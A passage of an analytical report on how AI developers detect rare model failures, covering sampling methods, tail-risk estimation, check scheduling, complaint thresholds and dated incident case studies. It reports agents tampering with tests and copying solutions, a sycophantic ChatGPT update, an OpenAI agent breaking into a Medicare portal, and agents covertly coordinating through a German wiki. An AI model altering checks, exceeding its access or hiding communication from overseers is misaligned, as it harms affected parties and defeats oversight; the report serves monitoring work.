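Like the 3/c limit, this formula assumes that failures are detected independently of one another. The assumption holds if the program picks conversations one at a time, however the failures are distributed among users. It does not hold if the program picks accounts and reads everything in them, as a developer might do to catch misuse that spans several conversations.

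Suppose all 300 failures fall in 10 accounts, with 30 in each. A sample of 0.1% of accounts has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999^10) of including at least one of the ten. The expected number of detections is still 0.24, because each affected account in the sample yields about 24 detections. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the developer would have to read 26% of all accounts, compared with 1.25% of conversations.

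Traffic can be very concentrated in a few accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) includes an analysis of a public platform that runs language models on request. In each of three one-hour windows, the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of all requests. About 1,600 to 3,100 accounts were active in each window, so a 0.1% sample of accounts would contain only two or three and probably miss all ten of the largest. These were mostly platform accounts, and consumer chatbot traffic is likely to be much more even. The figures also cover requests, not failures, but a fault that depends on how one customer has set up the model will be at least as concentrated as that customer's traffic.

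The advantage of account-level reading is that twenty-four similar flags from one customer are hard to dismiss as noise. A developer can get most of this benefit by sampling individual conversations and reading the rest of an account once a failure in it is confirmed.

### Inspecting some traffic more than the rest

Almost all conversations in a uniform sample contain no failure. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and inspects some of them at a higher rate. Suppose an update changed a feature that appears in 1% of conversations, or 300,000 of the 30 million. The developer still inspects 30,000 conversations but takes half of them from this group. The sampling rate rises to 5% inside the group and falls to 0.05% outside it.

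| Share of the 300 failures inside the chosen group | Expected detections | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1%, the same as its share of traffic | 0.24 | 21% |
| None | 0.12 | 11% |

Uniform sampling gives a 21% chance of detection in every row. With stratified sampling, a good guess about where the fault lies makes detection nearly certain, and the worst possible guess roughly halves the chance. Stratified sampling is therefore likely to help a developer who has any idea of what changed.

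The resulting sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the developer has to weight each detection by the inverse of its sampling rate before estimating the number of failures. A detection inside the group represents 20 failures and one outside it represents about 1,980, before any adjustment for sensitivity. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately skewing the sample and correcting for it afterwards when failures are too rare for their uniform sample.

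Targeted sampling picks individual conversations that show some sign of trouble, such as a complaint or a repeated question. Engineers do something similar with the records that ordinary software keeps of each request. *Gleaner* (2026) is a tool that chooses which of these records to keep. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, it scored 0.992 on a measure of how well it captured rare records, 3.5 times the score of a rival tool. Rare software requests often take an unusual route through the system, which a program can recognise, but a fluent wrong answer takes the same route as a right one. Targeted sampling also misses failures that leave no sign, such as a wrong answer that the user believed.

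### Comparing groups when nobody knows what to look for

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find failures that no one has described yet. It examines the actions AI agents take during a task, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out project-specific names. Another model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a projection places them on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together. Hodoscope then compares one group of agents with the others and highlights the parts of the map where that group's actions are unusually dense. It proposes actions from those parts for a person to read, spacing them out so that they don't all show the same thing. The person decides whether any of them is misbehaviour.

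Researchers measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating in three sets of coding tasks. In ImpossibleBench, the agents altered the tests meant to check their work, and in Commit0 and SWE-bench, they copied solutions from the project's history.

| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
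| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions spread evenly over the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On ImpossibleBench, cheating made up 1.1% of actions. Reviewing actions in random order should take about 1 / 0.011 = 91 actions to reach one instance of cheating, and it did. Hodoscope took 4. That result depended on comparing groups, but on the other two sets Hodoscope did almost as well without the comparison, because the cheating formed a dense cluster anyway. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three sets, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose HDBSCAN's settings.

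The tests favoured Hodoscope because the ranks count only actions within the group that cheated, so the reviewer was already looking at the right group. The cheating rate of 1.1% is also 1,100 times the failure rate in the running example. A sample of 30,000 conversations would contain 0.3 of the example's failures on average, and no ranking can reveal a failure that isn't in the sample. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehaviour may form no visible cluster, and that comparing groups is ineffective when they all misbehave equally often. For the example's fault, the developer could naturally compare conversations from before and after an update, but would need about 3 million of the later ones to have 30 failures on the map.

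### Making rare outputs common

A developer can also test the model without waiting for users to run into a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Their results show that a model can give a safe answer to a request once and still answer it harmfully if asked enough times. Llama-3.1-8B's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

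Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, but smaller samples usually miss rare harmful answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain none 95% of the time, and the estimated probability will be zero.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, and then correcting for the alteration. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. For each answer x, they calculate how probable it is under the original model, p(x), and under the altered one, r(x). The estimate from n answers is

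probability of harm = (1/n) × the sum of h(x) × p(x) / r(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose that half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original. The estimate is (1/500) × 250 × (1/5,000), or 1 in 10,000, and it rests on 250 harmful answers instead of probably none. In their tests, this matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and any errors by the judge carry straight through to the estimate.

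*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version, borrowed from physics, called umbrella sampling. The method draws several sets of samples, favouring unusual answers slightly in some and strongly in others, and combines them into one estimate. To produce the samples, a program repeatedly cuts an answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that keeps the samples in the intended proportions. The paper demonstrates the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, estimating how often its stories are very hard to read.

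The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces some kinds of harmful answer, a small sample will miss them and the estimate will probably be too low. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested various methods in *PosteriorBench* by collecting a billion answers from a small model and looking for simple behaviours with probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. No method they tried was both efficient and faithful to the real failures. Prompting the model to misbehave was efficient, but the results fell well short of matching the real failures. Training it on real examples got much closer, but somebody first has to find those examples, which is the work the method was meant to avoid.

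### Why a probability for chosen prompts is not a failure rate in use

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt leaves out how often people send that prompt. The failure rate in use is an average over all prompts, each weighted by its share of the traffic:

λ = the sum of (share of traffic × probability of failure)

A prompt that fails 19% of the time but makes up only 1 in 10 million conversations adds about 0.002 failures per 100,000 conversations. A family of ordinary prompts that fails once in 50,000 conversations but makes up half of all conversations adds 1 failure per 100,000, which is the entire rate in the running example. A test set of alarming prompts would include the first prompt but leave out the ordinary ones.

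The chance of a harmful answer can also vary greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. They conclude that an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

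Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 allow a direct comparison. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave.

| Category | Failures per 100,000 on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | 330 |
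| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0 | 4.6 | none |

No single conversion factor links the two columns, and in two categories the chosen prompts produced no failures even though real users encountered them regularly. The chosen prompts were also poor at predicting whether the real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where it changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as often as guessing would. Replaying a random sample of real messages predicted it correctly in 12.

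Replaying real messages can still give a wrong estimate of the failure rate when the test setting differs from the live one. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and the software that serves users.

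## Faults that begin and end between checks

Developers also test their live systems on a schedule. For example, a program might send the assistant a fixed set of prompts every night, and a grader marks the answers. Such a test needs no access to users' conversations, and the developer can repeat it exactly after each update. But it can find only faults that are present while the test is running.

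### The chance that a check meets the fault

If a check takes place every T hours, and a fault of d hours is equally likely to start at any moment, then

chance that a check falls within the fault = d / T, up to a maximum of 1

A three-hour fault has a 3 in 24 chance, or 12.5%, of overlapping with a daily check. To detect the fault, the check also has to include a prompt whose answer the fault spoils. If the check runs 100 prompts and the fault spoils 1% of answers, the chance of at least one spoiled answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The overall chance of detection is 0.125 × 0.63, or about 8%.

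Adding prompts to the nightly test can never raise the chance of catching the three-hour fault above 12.5%, but spreading them over the day can. If the same 100 prompts ran at even intervals, one every 14 minutes, 12 or 13 would fall inside the fault. If the fault spoils 1% of answers, the spread-out test has a 12% chance of getting a spoiled one, which is only a small gain. If the fault spoils half of all answers, the spread-out test is almost certain to find it, while the nightly test's chance remains 12.5%.

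For faults as rare as the one in the running example, how long the fault lasts hardly affects whether a nightly test catches it. The first section described three faults that each cause 300 failures, over 43 minutes, 3 days or 300 days. A nightly test of 100 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of catching any one of them, assuming that the test prompts resemble what users send. The shortest fault is less likely to be active during a test, but it affects a larger share of answers while it is active, and the two effects cancel. The test is limited here by its size, because it runs only 100 prompts a day, compared with 10 million conversations.

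When a fault spoils a large share of answers, detection depends mainly on whether a test runs while the fault is active. A fault that spoiled every answer for 43 minutes would cause 300,000 failures, but a nightly test would miss it 97% of the time.

The formula also assumes that faults start at random times, and many don't. Engineers release updates during working hours. If a bad update goes out at ten in the morning and somebody reverts it at five, a test that always runs at two at night cannot detect it, although d / T gives a 29% chance of detection. Running the test after every release fixes this problem, and running it at random times makes the formula accurate.

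### Why long faults are over-represented

Longer faults are more likely to overlap a check, so the faults that checks find last longer on average than faults in general. If a year has 90 three-hour faults and 10 three-day faults, a daily check that recognises any fault in progress will find all 10 of the long ones and about 11 of the short ones. Long faults make up 10% of the total but 47% of those found. The faults found last 35 hours on average, compared with 10 hours for all faults.

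A weaker check makes the distortion worse, because a long fault gets several chances to be caught. With 100 prompts a night and faults that spoil 1% of answers, the check finds 95% of the three-day faults and 8% of the three-hour ones, so the long faults' share of those found rises to 57%.

A developer can correct for this by weighting each fault by T / d. For example, if a daily check detects every fault active when it runs, each three-hour fault it finds counts as eight. The correction requires the start and end times of each fault, which release logs often supply. It also requires at least a few short faults in the sample, so it cannot estimate how many occurred in a year when the check found none.

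Finding a fault usually ends it, so a short fault may be one that somebody noticed quickly and that would otherwise have run for months. Published durations therefore depend as much on how fast people noticed and repaired faults as on how long faults last when nobody intervenes.

### When the evidence goes with the fault

Rolling back to an earlier version stops the failures but also removes the chance to observe them. To confirm a user's report afterwards, the developer needs either the conversations from the time of the fault or a working copy of the faulty version, with the same model, instructions, routing rules and supporting software, and possibly the same type of chip.

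Logs are the better of the two because detection then depends on which conversations the developer samples rather than on when it runs a check. If the developer kept every conversation, it can inspect the three hours in question, and the d / T ceiling no longer applies. This works only while the logs exist, so a developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can't use them to investigate a fault it first suspects after 31.

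Engineers can have trouble investigating a fault even when logs exist, because their access may be restricted. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The company limits when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. This protected users' privacy but kept engineers from the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

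One of the three was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. This depended on unrelated operations before and after, and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there despite extensive investigation. The company rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 anyway, which was surely the right decision for users, but we may never know whether that model had the bug.

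### Spikes that disappear in an average

Suppose a fault spoils 16% of requests for one hour and then stops. If traffic is even, the fault spoils 0.67% of that day's requests (16% / 24) and 0.1% of that week's. For the assistant in the running example, that is 67,000 spoiled conversations in the hour, but nobody would see the fault on a chart of daily quality that normally moves by a percentage point from one day to the next.

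The 16% is a real figure. It is the share of requests to Sonnet 4 that went to the wrong type of server in the worst hour of 31 August 2025. (The real fault also affected smaller shares of traffic before and after that hour, so 0.67% is not an estimate for that day.)

Averaging across platforms also hides how badly a fault affects one of them. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon and Google. The share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a single figure for all three would have understated the problem on Anthropic's own service.

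Averaging across requests hides how many people a fault reaches. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 44 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to return to it. Some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and the complaints contradicted one another.

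If a model normally gets 80% of 500 questions right, its score varies by chance with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the expected score by about 0.6 points, which is less than this variation. Repeating the same questions reduces the variation but does not remove it, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### How many extra complaints it takes

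Users complain even on days when nothing is wrong, so a developer has to decide how many complaints suggest a fault. People who measure faint radioactivity have the same problem, because a detector registers counts even with no sample in it. Lloyd Currie, a radiochemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), addressed it in a 1968 paper. According to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, NIST's appreciation of that paper, he began by calculating the detection limit of one simple measurement under eight definitions then in use. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

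Much of the confusion came from using one term for different quantities. Currie separated the threshold for raising an alarm from the true signal that would reliably cross it. He called the first the critical level. With the usual settings, background alone exceeds it 5% of the time. The second is the detection limit, the true signal that exceeds the critical level 95% of the time. For counts with a known average background B, they are

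critical level = 1.645 × √B

detection limit = 2.71 + 2 × critical level

Both formulas give amounts above the background. The first holds because a Poisson count has a standard deviation of √B, and a normally distributed value is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. The detection limit has to be about twice as high because the count also varies on the day of the fault and may well be low. The 2.71, which is 1.645 squared, allows for the slightly larger variation of a larger count.

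With a background of 100 complaints a day, the critical level is 16 extra complaints and the detection limit is 36. A fault that adds 16 complaints on average will set off the alarm about half the time. A developer who waits for 36 extra complaints before acting would miss half of the faults that produce 36 on average. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter in a manual for radiation laboratories, warns against using the detection limit this way.

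If 1% of failures draw a complaint, 36 extra complaints correspond to about 3,600 failures in a day. Without background complaints, the 3 / c rule gives a limit of 300 failures, so the background raises the limit twelvefold. In the running example, 100 failures a day add one complaint to the usual 100, which raises the chance of an alarm from about 5% to about 6%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the developer knows the background well. EPA's criterion is a background measurement at least ten times as long as the one under test, which here means ten ordinary days. A developer who only compares today with yesterday has two noisy counts instead of one, which raises the thresholds to 23 and 49 extra complaints and the detection limit to about 4,900 failures.

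Real background counts also vary more than the Poisson model predicts. EPA cautions that even radiation counts never follow the model exactly, and recommends measuring the variation directly where the model fails. Complaints are surely less regular than radioactive decay, since they depend on weekends, outages and the news. If their standard deviation were 20 a day instead of 10, the thresholds would be 33 and 69, and the detection limit would be about 6,900 failures.

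A 5% false-alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a year. A developer who will tolerate only one a year needs a critical level of 28 and a detection limit of 48.

Sorting complaints by content can improve detection more than any of this arithmetic. Very few people complain that an English question produced a word of Thai, so the background rate for that complaint is close to zero and the limit falls back to 300 failures. People complain every day that the answers have got worse, so a fault that produces only that complaint is harder to detect among the others.

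### Hourly and daily counts

A shorter window contains less background, so a brief fault stands out more. At 100 complaints a day, the average hour has 4.17. The normal approximation gives a critical level of 3.4 above that average, which puts the alarm at 8 complaints or more. But the normal distribution fits counts this small poorly, and the actual false-alarm rate at that threshold would be 6.2% instead of the intended 5%. The exact Poisson thresholds that EPA lists for small backgrounds put the alarm at 9 or more. The rate is then 2.7%, because a whole-number threshold cannot give exactly 5%.

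| Window | Alarm when complaints exceed | False alarms a year | Extra complaints for a 95% chance of an alarm | Failures, if 1% draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 116 | about 18 | 36 | 3,600 within the day |
| Hour | 8 | about 230 | 10 | 1,000 within the hour |
| Hour, stricter | 11 | about 11 | 14 | 1,400 within the hour |

The hourly count needs far fewer failures to detect a fault, but at the first threshold it produces a false alarm on about half of all days. Engineers who get that many false alarms soon stop investigating them. The stricter threshold solves this with little loss of sensitivity. It gives fewer false alarms than the daily count and still catches a one-hour fault with 1,400 failures, which the daily count would catch only 40% of the time.

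Slow faults reverse the comparison. If 3,600 failures are spread evenly over 24 hours, each hour gains only 1.5 complaints. The stricter hourly alarm then has just over a one-in-four chance of going off at any point in the day, compared with 95% for the daily count. A developer that wants to catch both kinds of fault has to run both, and to accept the false alarms from both. (An hourly count also needs a separate background for each hour, because users complain less at four in the morning.)

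EPA accepts the approximate alarm threshold when the background is well known and averages more than about 20 counts. If the developer has estimated the background from a single earlier period, EPA recommends the simplest formula only for about 100 counts or more. Below that, the errors can be large. If a complaint arrives 0.7 times a day on average, there is a 25% chance that yesterday had none and today has at least one. The simplest formula would raise an alarm on every such day.

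With no background, the exact detection limit is 3.0 instead of 2.71, the same 3 as in 3 / c. NIST credits this correction to a 1972 paper by Currie.

### Faults with published dates

Few developers publish when a fault began, when somebody found it and when it ended. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic did so for the three faults of 2025 and, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, for three changes to Claude Code. For Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, the times come from a statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

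| Fault | Began | Ended | Lasted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 29 April | 4–5 days | Not published |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, 11 pm Pacific time | 8 July, about 3 pm | 16 hours | Not published |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days or more | 0.8%, later 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September | 3–8 days | Not published |
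| Claude: compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Users who kept the default setting |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code: shorter replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Not published |

Somebody noticed, investigated and wrote up all eight faults. Each lasted at least 16 hours. Six were Anthropic's, probably due more to the company's willingness to publish than to the quality of its software.

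A nightly test would certainly have run during seven of these faults, and would have had a two-in-three chance of running during the Grok fault. Timing therefore explains little of why tests missed them. But this list includes only faults that somebody noticed, so it is not evidence that faults that begin and end unnoticed between tests are uncommon.

#### ChatGPT, April 2025

Before this release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it has since called wrong. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so running them more often would not have helped.

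The user trial may have made this fault look like an improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, the fault raises the approval ratings that such a trial depends on, and an alarm triggered by falling ratings will not detect it.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began the rollback on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

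The size of ChatGPT's audience must have helped expose the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them complained, there would be 5,000 complaints. At the same complaint rate, a service with the same fault and 50,000 users would get half a complaint on average.

#### Grok, July 2025

Grok's replies are public, so anyone on X could see them, and the antisemitic ones were obvious. xAI observed the problem on the morning of 8 July, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. That is at most 13 hours after the update. The statement does not mention an automated check. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes an earlier post in which the company thanked X's users for helping it identify the problem quickly.

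The 16-hour figure depends on xAI's account of the cause, an update that brought back outdated instructions. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points to a different change, made over the weekend of 4 July, when xAI edited Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that edit contributed, the fault began at least a day earlier than the company's statement implies.

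xAI also deleted the offending posts. It had good reason to, but anyone who now wants to count the failures, or to check whether some came before 7 July, has to rely on other people's copies.

#### Claude, August and September 2025

The first of these faults began on 5 August and for 24 days sent only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. In Currie's terms, the extra complaints had not clearly passed the critical level. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped. Engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

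Either very few users complained or the background was very high, probably. On the assistant in the running example, 0.8% of traffic is 80,000 conversations a day. If 1% of those drew a complaint, there would be 800 complaints on top of the usual 100, and the alarm would go off on the first day. The failures would stay below the detection limit of 36 extra complaints only if fewer than one in 2,200 drew a complaint. Anthropic has not published its volumes, so this shows only that 1% may be too high an estimate. Misrouted requests also did not always produce answers that users would recognise as bad.

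Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups of users first. The tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since committed to running its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, because a test that takes a different route through the servers cannot detect a routing error.

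The fault's end date depends on which event is counted as the end. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own service and until 18 September to reach Amazon's. In its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, reported ten minutes later that it saw no ongoing issues, and marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

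#### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the first of the three changes, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, so that the tool would not appear to freeze. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which the company judged worth the extra speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. Whether this counts as a fault is debatable, since the tool did what Anthropic intended.

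The second was a bug. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. Instead, the tool cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. A test that sends its prompts one after another never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it could run throughout the 15 days without triggering the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

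The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and scores on one of them fell by 3%.

Because the changes overlapped and affected different users, the result looked like a vague, general decline, much as it had the year before. Anthropic credits users with the discovery, particularly those who sent feedback through the tool or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and complained that the company had been "gaslighting" its customers. It also quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who considered the tool unusable for complex engineering.

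One remedy is to release changes gradually, starting with a small group. This protects everyone outside the group, but a small group also produces few complaints. If 1% of the assistant's users get an update, they normally send about one complaint a day. The exact Poisson threshold is then 3, and an alarm is 95% likely only if the update causes about 675 failures among the group's 100,000 daily conversations, a failure rate of 0.7%. Pooling two weeks of complaints lowers the detectable rate to about 0.1%. Releasing the update to everyone would lower it to 0.036% in a single day, but at that rate the update would cause 3,600 failures that day.

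## How long reports take and where the time goes

An alarm or a complaint is only the start of a record. Somebody then has to find out what happened, decide that it is worth reporting, tell the people affected or an authority, and publish an account that a database editor can use. Each of these steps takes time, and the reporting delay is their sum:

reporting delay = failure to discovery + discovery to decision + decision to notification + notification to publication + publication to database entry

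The steps included in the total delay depend on the record. For a developer's own log, the delay includes only discovery. For a regulator's file, it also includes a decision and a notification, and for a public database it usually includes all five steps. The same failure can reach one record after two months and another after three, so each reporting system has its own completeness curve, F(t). Outsiders sometimes publish before the developer has notified anybody, and then the public delay does not include the middle steps.

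Two cases from 2026 have enough published dates to show where the delay occurred. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing at the time. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in chronological order. Dates here are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

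| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

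Press reports usually put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* does, counting from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes two time zones. The breach happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California. On either clock the gap is 83 days. (One day hardly matters here, but it would matter a great deal for a 24-hour deadline.)

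OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, and possibly earlier, so discovery took at most 54 of the 83 days and the steps after it took at least 29. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company came across the Australian breaches while reviewing its training after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, a search in August would have found nothing from 19 June.

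Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company then waited to contact those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He now thinks waiting was a mistake and that a partial warning is better than a late one.

The email went to a public address for security tip-offs. Services Australia checked it once a day, and the minister responsible said that it attracted hoaxes. This is another example of the background problem, because a genuine warning looked much like the false ones. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, spent the next working days checking that the weakness was real, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

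Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, about 14 weeks after it happened. The government, like OpenAI, had a reason to keep quiet until then. Its staff were worried that the company might go public before they were ready. On 18 September the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The portal had already been offline for three days by then, which weakens the usual reason for keeping a flaw quiet while engineers fix it.

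Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had gone 12 weeks without reporting it, so how long the public waited to learn of it depended almost entirely on what OpenAI found in its own logs and when it chose to share that.

Discovery can be much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. He said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it suggests that most of the 83 days were avoidable.

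### The German wiki

DSEWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May and June 2026, agents working on timed research tasks used it as a message board to leave answers and source links for one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. A moderator had deleted pages, but they remained in the edit history, so Sydney Von Arx and three other independent researchers were able to reconstruct them and publish them on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

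The dates below come from SiliconANGLE and Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), both of which draw on the researchers' report.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first post |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start posting on DSEWiki | 24 May | 0 |
| A moderator notices and cleans up | 2 June | 9 |
| Traffic jumps, with about 13,000 edits in a week | 16 June | 23 |
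| Visitors from OpenAI's own network browse the site | 21 June | 28 |
| The agents' activity stops | 22 June | 29 |
| A last flurry of edits | 1–2 July | 38–39 |
| The researchers publish | 4 September | 103 |

It is hard to say when the failure was discovered. The moderator saw the posts on day 9 but treated them as spam, so the failure was detected but not attributed. The visits on day 28 came from people, or at least from something that browsed like a person, and the editing stopped the next day. Somebody at OpenAI probably knew by then. But Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported in September that the company's officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago", which sounds more like August.

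If discovery took place on 21 June, it took 28 of the 103 days and the later steps took 75. If it took place in early August, discovery took about 70 days and the later steps about 30. Both dates could be right, because an engineer may know about a problem long before an executive does, so a legal deadline that starts at "awareness" depends on whose awareness counts.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it classified the episode as research, and it reports research findings about misbehaving models in a paper or a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). It handled the Hugging Face attack through its security process and disclosed it the next day. The wiki posts did less harm to security, so the two cases did not call for identical treatment. Still, how OpenAI classified each case seems to have affected the delay more than the time needed to investigate it did.

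OpenAI had decided not to disclose the episode, and the researchers published it anyway. If they had not looked for traces of agents after the Hugging Face attack, the episode might never have become public, so calling the 103 days a delay may be too generous. In the earlier formula, this is a low capture probability, c, rather than a slow F(t). A table of delays doesn't show which reports were already on their way and which came out only because an outsider got lucky.

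Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more cases in traces that had been public all summer. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who, within hours of the report, began finding more sites that agents had used, and who kept finding them.

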